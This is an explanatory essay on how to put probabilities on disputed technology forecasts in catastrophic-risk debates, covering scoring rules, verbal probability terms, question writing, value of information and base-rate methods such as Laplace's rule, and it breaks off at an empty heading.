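# How to put probabilities on disputed technology forecasts in arguments about catastrophic risk

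## What a probability for a future technology means

Arguments about catastrophic risk concern events that would kill a large share of humanity or all of it. Many of these arguments depend on forecasts of what some technology will be able to do. In probabilistic forecasting, forecasters state how likely a described event is to happen by a fixed date, using a number between 0 and 1 or a percentage. Meteorologists, nuclear engineers and intelligence analysts developed many of the methods in the twentieth century. More recently, researchers have applied them to the long-run dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war and pandemics.

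An argument about catastrophic risk from a future technology usually combines a forecast about the technology, a route from the technology to mass harm, and a weight on that harm. Suppose someone argues that by 2050 AI systems will be able to design a pathogen deadlier than any in nature, that somebody will then use one to start a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, and that so many deaths would be bad enough to justify large sacrifices now. A critic who replies "this is speculative" could be rejecting the forecast, the route or the weight, and putting a number on each would make clear which. Separate numbers can also reveal disagreements that a single total hides. For example, two people might both put the probability of this pandemic at 1%. One thinks the capability has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 2% chance of leading to the pandemic, while the other puts these probabilities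 at 5% and 20%. They agree on the total but have very different views of both the technology and the people who would use it.

Risk analysts have a technical version of this scheme. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined a risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage. They objected to the popular formula "probability times consequence" because it treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a large chance of a small one. They answered critics who say that no list of scenarios is complete by adding a category called "other" and asking what probability it deserves. The triplets do not determine how much weight the damage should get. An analyst can count deaths, but how many expected deaths would justify halting a line of research is a question about values.

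### Probability for something that happens once

People need to reason about events that have never happened before, though some people hold that such events have no probability. They define probability as frequency, the share of cases in which an event occurs over many repetitions, and nobody can count how often a new technology has destroyed civilisation in comparable worlds. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the example of the first heart transplant patient, whose surgeon put the chance of survival at 70% when there were no earlier operations to count.

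The surgeon offered a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. Kaplan and Garrick define it with a lottery basket. The basket holds 1,000 numbered coupons, well mixed, and a blindfolded person is about to draw one. "Probability 0.632" means the confidence that person has that the coupon will be number 632 or lower. Anyone equally confident about the outcome of a horse race or a war can use the same number. The frequency in the basket only marks the scale, as a standard metre does for length.

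Two people can hold different probabilities for the same event without either making a mistake, because a probability depends on what a person knows. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter tosses a coin, looks at it, covers it and asks his audience for their probability of heads. After some hesitation, most people say "50–50", although the outcome is already fixed and Spiegelhalter knows it. His title comes from the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti, who wrote that probability does not exist. *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”* (Costa, 2026) points out that de Finetti was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world.

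Philosophers often define degrees of belief by betting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. This definition gives people a reason to keep their probabilities consistent. Someone who puts 30% on a catastrophe and 80% on its absence would pay 30 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it happens and 80 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't, spending $1.10 to get back $1. The definition works less well for some catastrophes. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. The price he would pay reveals little about how likely he thought that was, since he could never have spent the winnings. The usual solution is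 to ask what price a person regards as fair, whether or not anybody bets.

Odds express a probability as a ratio, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 10% probability is odds of 1:9, and 50% is even odds. Odds are useful for low probabilities, which are typical of catastrophic risks. A drop from 1% to 0.1% is less than one percentage point, but it changes the odds from 1:99 to 1:999, about a tenfold difference. A drop of the same size from 50% barely changes the odds.

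### Calibration and scoring

Consistency is a weak test, because probabilities can be perfectly consistent and still absurd. We also have to check them against events. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, of the many events given a 20% probability, about 20% happen. A single forecast is therefore neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, we can't judge the forecaster's calibration without other days on which the forecaster also said 70%.

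Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a forecaster is informative. If 20 of 100 questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell one question from another. A 第二 forecaster who gives 80% to 20 of the questions, of which 16 happen, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 happen, is just as well calibrated and far more informative. A forecaster can even be worse calibrated and closer to the truth on every question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* cites the philosopher Joyce for this point. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who says 50% throughout is calibrated. One who says 70% for the five that happen and 30% for the five that don't is miscalibrated, because all of the "70%" events happened, but those forecasts are still better than a flat 50%.

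Scoring rules combine calibration and informativeness in one figure. The best known goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Write p for the forecast and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. Then

Brier score = (p − y)²

averaged over questions, and lower is better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event fails to happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens. On the 100 questions above, the forecaster who always says 20% averages 0.16 and the more informative colleague 0.07. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) treats the two qualities separately, under the names reliability (calibration) and resolution (informativeness). The whole gap between 0.16 and 0.07 is resolution.

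The squaring is what makes honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where lower is better. The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when p equals q. With a true belief of 10%, the honest report has an expected score of 0.09, while rounding down to 0% raises it to 0.10 and exaggerating to 30% raises it to 0.13. If the score were instead the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the honest 10% would average 0.18 and a false 0% only 0.10, so the rule would reward people for denying every risk they thought less likely than not. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule strictly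 proper when stating one's real belief is the only way to get the best expected score.

Their other main example is the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −log p if the event happens, −log(1 − p) if it does not

With natural logarithms, a 10% forecast scores 0.11 if the event fails to happen and 2.30 if it happens. This rule is strictly proper too, but it is much harsher on misplaced confidence. If an event does happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is, so the choice of rule matters where small probabilities do. (Neither rule is of much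 use for events so rare that no record of them builds up.)

Published Brier scores can be compared directly only if they use the same version of the formula. Some tournaments add the squared error for "it happens" to the squared error for "it does not", which doubles every score. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) prints this two-part formula for a 60% forecast but gives the one-part results, 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. The two-part scores are 0.32 and 0.72.

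### Why analysts ask for numbers

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds that meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65–35 in favour of an attack, which jolted his questioner, who had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds of an attack ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

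Kent drew up a chart matching five expressions to ranges of probability, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). Some colleagues laughed at it. Others, whom he called the "poets", thought a writer on such matters could convey only a general sense. To measure how far readers differ, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. Wark counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one.

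| Phrase | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers' most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

So the poets were wrong about "probably" but largely right about "serious possibility", which people took to mean anything from about 25% to 95%. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, describes a more recent online quiz taken by more than 5,000 people. Of its 19 phrases, "realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of answers, though it officially means 40–50% in British intelligence reports. Kucharski's participants were volunteers and may not resemble officials, but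 Wark had found a similar spread among people who wrote estimates for a living. Official definitions only partly solve the problem because readers often ignore them, as *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) observes.

The meaning of a phrase like "a good chance" also depends on the event it describes. Mellers and colleagues report that "a good chance" of being assaulted sounded greater to most people than "a good chance" of rain tomorrow. Readers may therefore hear the severity of a catastrophe in a word that the writer meant only for its likelihood.

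Ordinary words don't distinguish well between low probabilities. According to Kent, an analyst who writes that something will "almost certainly not" happen gives it a chance of perhaps five percent or less. An engineer who puts the chance at 5% and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% could both agree with that sentence, though their estimates differ by a factor of fifty. A critique without numbers is also impossible to score. A critic who calls a technology "unlikely" can claim to have been right whether it arrives or not, and so never builds up a record that would give others a reason to listen. The critic's opponents also can't tell how much they would have to change their estimates to reach agreement. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, observes that hearings and workshops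 on AI risk tend to assume that the risk is big enough to matter, while hardly anyone states the probability they start from.

A probability on its own leaves out the reasons behind it, and Karger grants that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online. It also doesn't show how much evidence there is. A forecaster might give 50% both for a coin they have examined and for a question they have never thought about. Kaplan and Garrick wanted a whole curve, with a probability for each level of damage, because a single figure doesn't show whether the feared event would kill thousands or billions. A number also lacks the emphasis that a phrase can carry. According to Teigen (2025), "a chance" draws attention to the event happening and "a doubt" to its not happening, whereas "10%" by itself does neither. Forecasters can make up for most of this by writing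 down their reasons and a range next to the number, which takes little effort.

### Specialists and superforecasters

There is a case for paying attention to the probability estimates of two groups. The first is specialists in the technology. Someone who builds AI models or studies pathogens can see routes to harm, and obstacles on the way, that an outsider would miss.

The other group has a track record from forecasting tournaments on world events, which a research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions. At the end of each year, it named the top 2% "superforecasters". Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters stayed accurate year after year and across many topics, whereas people who had ranked that highly by luck should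 have slipped back towards the average the next year. Superforecasters' fine distinctions between probabilities also made their forecasts more accurate. When researchers rounded forecasts to the seven verbal categories that US intelligence uses, the mean Brier score got worse by 6.1% for superforecasters, compared with 0.5% for untrained individuals.

Karger reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists put the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6% on average, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. Both extinction figures are below the 10–30% that Wark's respondents attached to "unlikely", so calling extinction "unlikely" would have overstated the probability that either group gave it.

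Karger suggests that the two groups may disagree because superforecasters know too little about the subject or because specialists are biased towards seeing danger. The superforecasters' record comes from tournaments that lasted four years in all, and their accuracy on elections and treaties may not carry over to a question about 2100. Specialists have no better record on extinction, and people who already think a danger is large are probably more likely to make a career of studying it. Karger adds that nobody yet knows how to get reliable forecasts of very improbable events from either group, and that all these figures could be too high or too low.

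## Turning a critique into questions that can be answered

A forecaster can't assign a probability to an objection like "this is speculative". They need a question whose answer both sides will accept once it is known. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that the bold claims and counterclaims in public argument about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". Most of the work of turning an objection into a question is finding out what the critic meant.

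### From an objection to a question

We can turn a critique into a forecasting question by starting with the critic's own terms and asking what nobody will observe by a given date if the critic is right. For example, someone who says that useful household robots are decades away is predicting that certain machines will not be on sale in 2035, and we can ask which machines. A critic who can't name any such event may be objecting to the argument's tone or to the weight it gives the harm, and a forecast can't settle either objection.

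Once there is an event, the question writer sets the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it has happened: a threshold, a date, a deciding source and rules for unclear cases. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) wrote 75 such questions about AI from interviews, mostly with specialists. One interviewee's warning sign was an AI accident that kills more than 100 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The finished question resolves "yes" if an AI system causes at least 100 deaths before 2050, or more than $1 billion of damage within a year, provided later analyses don't attribute the incident entirely to human error or malice. The last condition addresses a case the interviewee hadn't mentioned, in which somebody deliberately uses a working AI system to do the damage.

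When nothing can be measured, a named person's judgment can settle the question. Another of the 75 questions depends on whether the philosopher Joe Carlsmith will say, by 2030, that he is at least 90% confident that there is an AI system that fits his definition of a strategically aware planner. If he is unavailable, a panel of experts answers instead.

The writers drafted several versions of each question and compared how much of the original idea each version kept, how easily somebody could decide the answer, and how much effort forecasters would need to understand it. They also imagined cases in which the rules would produce a "yes" when what the interviewee cared about had not happened, or a "no" when it had. Keeping the original idea conflicts with keeping the question simple, because a question that follows the idea closely tends to collect conditions. Each added requirement makes the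 question harder to read and a "yes" less likely. When a question had become too predictable, the writers moved thresholds or dropped conditions, since forecasters learn little from an answer they already expect.

### What "never" meant in the dispute over molecular assemblers

One sentence of criticism can contain several forecasts. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, devices that would build objects by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. He warned that self-copying assemblers would threaten life on Earth. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley asked how soon such robots would arrive and answered "never".

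That claim covered more than one forecast, although it sounds like a single forecast with a probability of zero. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces the letters the two men exchanged. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to hold the atoms in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Both men therefore agreed that the fingers would not work, but this left open whether some other design would.

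Smalley then granted that an enzyme-like tool could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work only in water, so a machine built around them could not make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would use conveyors and positioning devices to bring the molecules together. In his last letter Smalley conceded that pushing molecules together produces a reaction, but he thought it would usually be the wrong one, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short". By this point they disagreed about how many reactions mechanical positioning can control, a question that experiments could help to answer.

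Smalley's conclusion was about robots that copy themselves, but *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that his two objections to fingers count against mechanosynthesis (building by mechanically positioning molecules), not against self-replication. Drexler wrote that his factories could build more factories but would involve no swarms of roaming robots. He still saw a danger, since he compared a country's failure to develop the technology to unilateral disarmament. The route to harm in his letters was therefore military advantage, and rejecting the story of runaway robots does not rule it out.

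The table separates these claims. Its last column gives examples of questions that a forecaster might write for each.

| Claim | Where the two men stood | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible: fingers can't place single atoms as an assembler would need | They agreed | None needed |
| Not with this method: dry mechanical positioning controls very few reactions | Smalley asserted it, Drexler denied it | By the end of 2040, will two independent laboratories have built the same structure of at least 1,000 atoms by mechanical positioning in a vacuum? |
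| Not soon: the engineering will take many decades | Drexler expected a long effort in several stages and gave no date | By the end of 2050, will a factory of this kind have built a working copy of itself? |
| Possible but harmless | Smalley thought a water-based machine would have many weaknesses, and Drexler foresaw military danger | If such a factory exists by 2050, will weapons made with it kill a million people by 2060? |

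Someone who gives the laboratory result a 60% chance and the working copy 5% would agree with Drexler about the chemistry and with most of his critics about the schedule. Drexler's first letter ends with a remark by Smalley that separates possibility from timing. Smalley said that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and that those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

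### A worked example: agents that fail at long tasks

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The critique "AI agents fail at long tasks, so they cannot cause a catastrophe soon" combines an observation about present agents, a forecast that their weakness will last, and an inference that agents with this weakness cannot cause a catastrophe. Anyone can check the observation now, but the forecast and the inference need probabilities.

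The forecast can be defined using estimates from the evaluation organisation METR, which measures the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate by how long the task takes skilled people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel of specialists predicts near-term progress on this benchmark, and earlier forecasts of task length can already be compared with results. A question writer might define the limit as holding if, by 31 December 2028, METR has not credited any agent with an 80% success rate on tasks that take skilled people a month (160 working hours). The threshold has to be beyond what agents can do when the question is written, because otherwise the answer would already be known. "Catastrophe" could mean that the actions of AI agents kill at least a million people by the same date.

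The rules should also cover unclear cases. METR may publish a wide range, so the rules should specify its central estimate. If METR stops publishing, or runs out of tasks long enough to measure and the figure stays low whatever agents can do, a named panel could decide. The test could also overstate what agents can do, because an agent might pass on tidy software tasks and still fail at a month of messy laboratory work. A critic concerned with laboratory work should say so before the forecasts begin and ask for a different test.

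Now let q be the probability that the limit holds, p₁ the probability of catastrophe if it does, and p₂ the probability of catastrophe if it does not. The two cases can't both occur, and one of them must, so the total probability is

total risk = q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₂

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p₁ = 0.1% and p₂ = 2%. Someone who doubts that the limit will last and sets q at 30% gets 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 2% = 1.43%. A critic who sets q at 80% gets 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%. The critic's estimate is about two-thirds lower, which is a substantial reduction but does not justify saying "cannot". Even for the critic, more than four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the limit fails. To bring the total below 0.2%, the critic would have to be about 95% sure that the limit holds, and even certainty would only bring the total down to p₁.

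The critique matters only to the extent that p₁ and p₂ differ. If p₁ were 1.5%, raising q from 30% to 80% would reduce the total only from 1.85% to 1.6%, so arguing about benchmarks would have little effect on either side's estimate. p₁ might be that close to p₂, because a malicious person could split a long project into short tasks and give each one to an agent, or because a single short task might do enough damage. The critic can answer that every handover still depends on a person who has to understand the plan and might abandon it. The original sentence left out this argument about the size of p₁.

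Writing the parts down also exposes contradictions. Suppose someone gives a total risk of 1%, a 70% chance that the limit fails and a 2% risk if it does. That case alone contributes 1.4%, more than the stated total. McCaslin and colleagues programmed their survey to detect such answers and ask the respondent to revise them. The essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes an expert who starts with 10% for some event, works through a related question and finds that the pieces add up to 13%. Its formula for scoring questions allows for the mismatch, on the grounds that a question must be informative if thinking about it changes a person's mind. Both approaches are reasonable, but a published total should agree with its parts.

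### Choosing questions that would change minds

A question needs more than clear resolution criteria to be worth asking. Its value of information depends on how much each possible answer would change someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and on how likely that person thinks each answer is. A question is of little use to people if no answer would change their estimates, or if they consider the only answers that would to be almost impossible.

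Write U for the catastrophe, c for the event in the candidate question, and P(U|c) for the probability of U if c happens. McCaslin and colleagues measure how far an answer moves a forecast from b to a with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(a, b) = a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

It is zero when a equals b and grows as they move apart. The value of information (VOI) is the average movement over the two possible answers, each weighted by its probability:

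VOI = P(c)·KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c)·KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

This equals how much a forecaster expects learning the answer to improve their logarithmic score on the catastrophe question. The forecaster has to supply only P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), because P(U|not c) then follows from the total-probability formula.

The result is hard to compare between people, since someone who starts near zero has little room to move. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a man who puts the catastrophe at one in a million. If he is consistent, he can expect at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises his estimate to 0.1%. They therefore divide by the largest value that any question could have for that person, which is the value of an answer that settles U completely. This maximum is the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty:

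H(U) = −P(U)·log P(U) − (1 − P(U))·log(1 − P(U))

percentage of maximum = 100 × VOI / H(U)

In the agent example, the METR question scores about 5% of the maximum for the person with q = 30% and about 15% for the critic with q = 80%. The critic can learn more from it because a failure of the limit would raise the critic's estimate fourfold, from 0.48% to 2%. With p₁ at 1.5% and q at 30%, the score drops below 0.2%, and the forecasters should look for another question. The candidate event must also be separate from the catastrophe. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* rules out questions whose criteria overlap with those of U, because a question like "the catastrophe happens and so does something else" would score well without being informative.

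McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to test a method for finding good questions, which builds a conditional tree. This diagram starts with a forecast of the ultimate event and branches into earlier events that would raise or lower the forecast. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. They then suggested events with at least a 10% chance of happening by around 2030 that would raise this estimate a lot, chose the best one, said how far it would move the estimate, and repeated the exercise for later dates. Despite a $1,000 prize for the best questions, many interviewees proposed dramatic, improbable events rather than more likely, duller ones.

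Eight superforecasters then rated the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each at first and then about 20 minutes on each one that remained. For comparison, they also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The table lists the top three questions from the interviews and three of the top four from the platforms.

| Question | Origin | Average percentage of maximum VOI |
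|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, movement or other basics (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning (by 2030) | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the core of superintelligence alignment (by mid-2027) | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A machine passes the Turing test in a well-known public bet | Platforms | 0.27% |
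| Machines reach parity with human intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions with later dates, the ratio was eleven, but it was not statistically significant. The popular questions were easy to beat in one respect, because users choose what interests them and the platforms don't select for value of information. Even so, the comparison supports the point that a question about a milestone such as the Turing test can attract hundreds of forecasters when its answer would barely change a sceptic's estimate of the probability of extinction.

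Eight raters is a small sample, and all of them started out putting the chance of extinction below 1%. They had also been through a long debate with people worried about AI, as part of a search for cruxes between the opposed groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises that search. The averages depend heavily on single answers. The question about AI cutting people off ranked first among the 2030 questions for both the superforecasters and a separate group of 11 specialists, but in each group one person's high rating raised the average, and at least one person learned little or nothing from the question. The quick first pass also worked badly for the specialists. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues had kept one random question from the bottom half of the list, and the specialists ranked it second among those for 2030. Above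 all, the scores record how far people expect to change their minds, and nobody can compare that with how far they actually do until the questions resolve.

The highest-scoring question is also about a late stage, when AI has already caused large-scale deaths and the response has failed. By then, policymakers will have lost much of the time in which a warning would have helped, so they may prefer a lower-scoring question with an earlier date.

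Interviewing and drafting questions carefully on this scale takes a lot of labour. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and suggest that language models or paid crowds could do some of the work. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes a small trial of language models at a forecasting conference in 2023. Participants rated follow-up questions without knowing who had written them, and on average rated those from a specially trained GPT-3.5 as more informative than those written by people there. Anyone can try the rating task on Metaculus' forecasting site through *Conditional Trees* (2024), which pairs the extinction question with four of the most informative indicators and collects a forecast for each answer.

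### A dispute over three scenarios

Wording can spoil a question even when experienced researchers write it. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects monthly forecasts from 339 specialists. In the first survey, the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then asked what percentage of the panel would say, at that time, that each scenario best matched what had happened. In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it resolves most customer complaints. Household robots can load a dishwasher, but slowly and with occasional help.

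In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, Bouchard (2025) objected that the slow scenario already involved a great deal of progress, so panelists who expected less had no option of their own, and the available options might have raised their expectations. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that "best matching" covers any outcome below the slow scenario, that other questions in the survey allow for very low progress, and that more scenarios would have tired respondents. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the answers didn't suggest that panelists saw the slow scenario as a high bar. He agreed that an option for progress below all three scenarios might have been better.

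Bouchard answered that nobody can detect a framing effect from one version of a question. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for full automation was 2047 when the question was about "tasks" and 2116 when it was about "occupations", although the two versions differed in other ways too. Bouchard is right that a test needs more than one version. To measure the effect, the organisers would have to give different versions to randomly chosen parts of the panel. Murphy wrote that the team was running tests of framing, but without one for this question, the size of any effect is unknown.

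The exchange also showed that people interpreted the same scenario very differently. Bouchard thought the slow scenario described AI at or near human level in all areas, Tereick thought most of it was close to what systems could already do in 2025, and Murphy reported that some panelists believed it had already come true. Two panelists could therefore give the same answer and expect very different futures. A benchmark score is much harder to interpret in two ways, though it captures much less of what people care about.

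In a separate mistake, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, when the panelists had predicted its share of the panel's votes. Bouchard compared this to confusing a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote with a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguished the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who will choose it. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is the best answer if forecasts are scored by squared error, but if they are scored by absolute error, the best answer is 20%. Few people would work this out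 in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

Ezra Karger of the institute defended the design on the grounds that the organisers can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward accuracy, while nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress". He also thought the error didn't much affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it concerned one of 18 questions. The institute corrected the text, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid", but we still can't tell what each respondent had in mind. For future surveys, titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario, so that readers learn what the experts believe, and adding a question about the panel's eventual vote that the organisers can score.

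## Making a first estimate

Once a question has clear resolution criteria, a forecaster needs a number to start from. They can look up a base rate, which is how often similar events happened in the past, extend a trend, or build a causal argument by breaking the event into steps and multiplying their probabilities. These methods can give answers that differ by a factor of ten or more, so it helps to know what each one assumes.

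### Base rates and the choice of comparison class

A forecaster who uses a base rate assumes that the new case resembles the old ones in the ways that affect the outcome. The choice of old cases, called the comparison class, can decide the answer. One disputed question is whether AI systems will take control of the world from humanity. If we count past inventions, none has done so, and the probability looks tiny. If we count species that share a planet with a much more intelligent one, such as chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on people, the probability looks high. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the chimpanzee comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. People will also design AI systems, whereas chimpanzees had no say in human evolution. When plausible classes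 give answers this far apart, a forecaster who publishes only one answer hides most of the uncertainty.

A technology that has never existed has no successes to count, but its failures to appear still carry some information. The mathematician Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of N days. He assumed that the daily chance of a sunrise could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The general form of his answer, the rule of succession, is

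probability of success on the next trial = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) tries the rule on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. AI research began in 1956, and after 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of 16 more years without AGI is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

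Davidson rejects this estimate because the rule gives the very first trial a 50% chance. Anyone who had applied it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson's "semi-informative priors" keep Laplace's way of learning from failure but take the first-trial probability from comparison classes. If that probability is 1/X and the forecaster still adds one imaginary success, then after n failures

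probability of success within the next m trials = m / (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. For AGI, Davidson considers classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and favours first-year probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100. With 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. The 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Decades of failure are therefore weak evidence that AGI must be far off, except for a critic who would have expected early success.

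The result also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson compares defining a trial as a calendar year, as an increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and as an increase in the computing used to develop AI systems.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
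| Growth in computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's weighted average is about 8%, and other plausible inputs give anything from 1% to 18%. A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the model, objects that there is no clear "first trial" for AGI, let alone a sensible probability for it. Davidson answers that the trials needn't be literal, because the formula is just one way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might take. This resolves the objection about defining a first trial, but the first-trial probability is still a judgment based on little evidence, and it affects the result more than any other input.

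The method also doesn't account for progress in AI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version with X = 300 gives 2.6% for the ten years to 2036, less than the 4% it gave in 2021, however much AI systems have improved since then. Davidson intended the estimate as a starting point for forecasters to revise with evidence of such progress.

### Extending a trend

The computing row in the table already depends on a trend. Davidson expected computing to grow quickly, so many trials fall before 2036, which raises the central estimate from 4% to 15%.

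Someone who extends a trend assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue at about the same strength. Simple trend rules have beaten individual forecasters in some comparisons, and they take only minutes to apply. The earlier question was whether an AI agent will reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks by the end of 2028. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best agent at the end of 2026 reaches that rate on ten-hour tasks. Task length must then double four times to reach 160 hours, about a month of work. If it doubles every six months, agents get there right at the deadline, and if it doubles every nine months, they get there a year late. The forecast therefore depends on how likely the doubling time is to be six months or less. A forecaster who thinks this is 70% likely should put a 30% probability on agents missing the deadline.

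Extending a trend line gives a date, not a probability. To get a probability, the forecaster has to estimate how much the rate of growth might vary, and a short record may contain no example of a change. Growth can slow when money or chips run short, or speed up if AI systems do more of the work of developing AI. The forecaster also has to know the threshold at which the technology would arrive. Computing power may double ten more times without anyone knowing which doubling, if any, would bring AGI. For the last steps of an argument about catastrophe, such as people losing control of machines, there is usually no trend to extend.

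### Carlsmith's chain of premises

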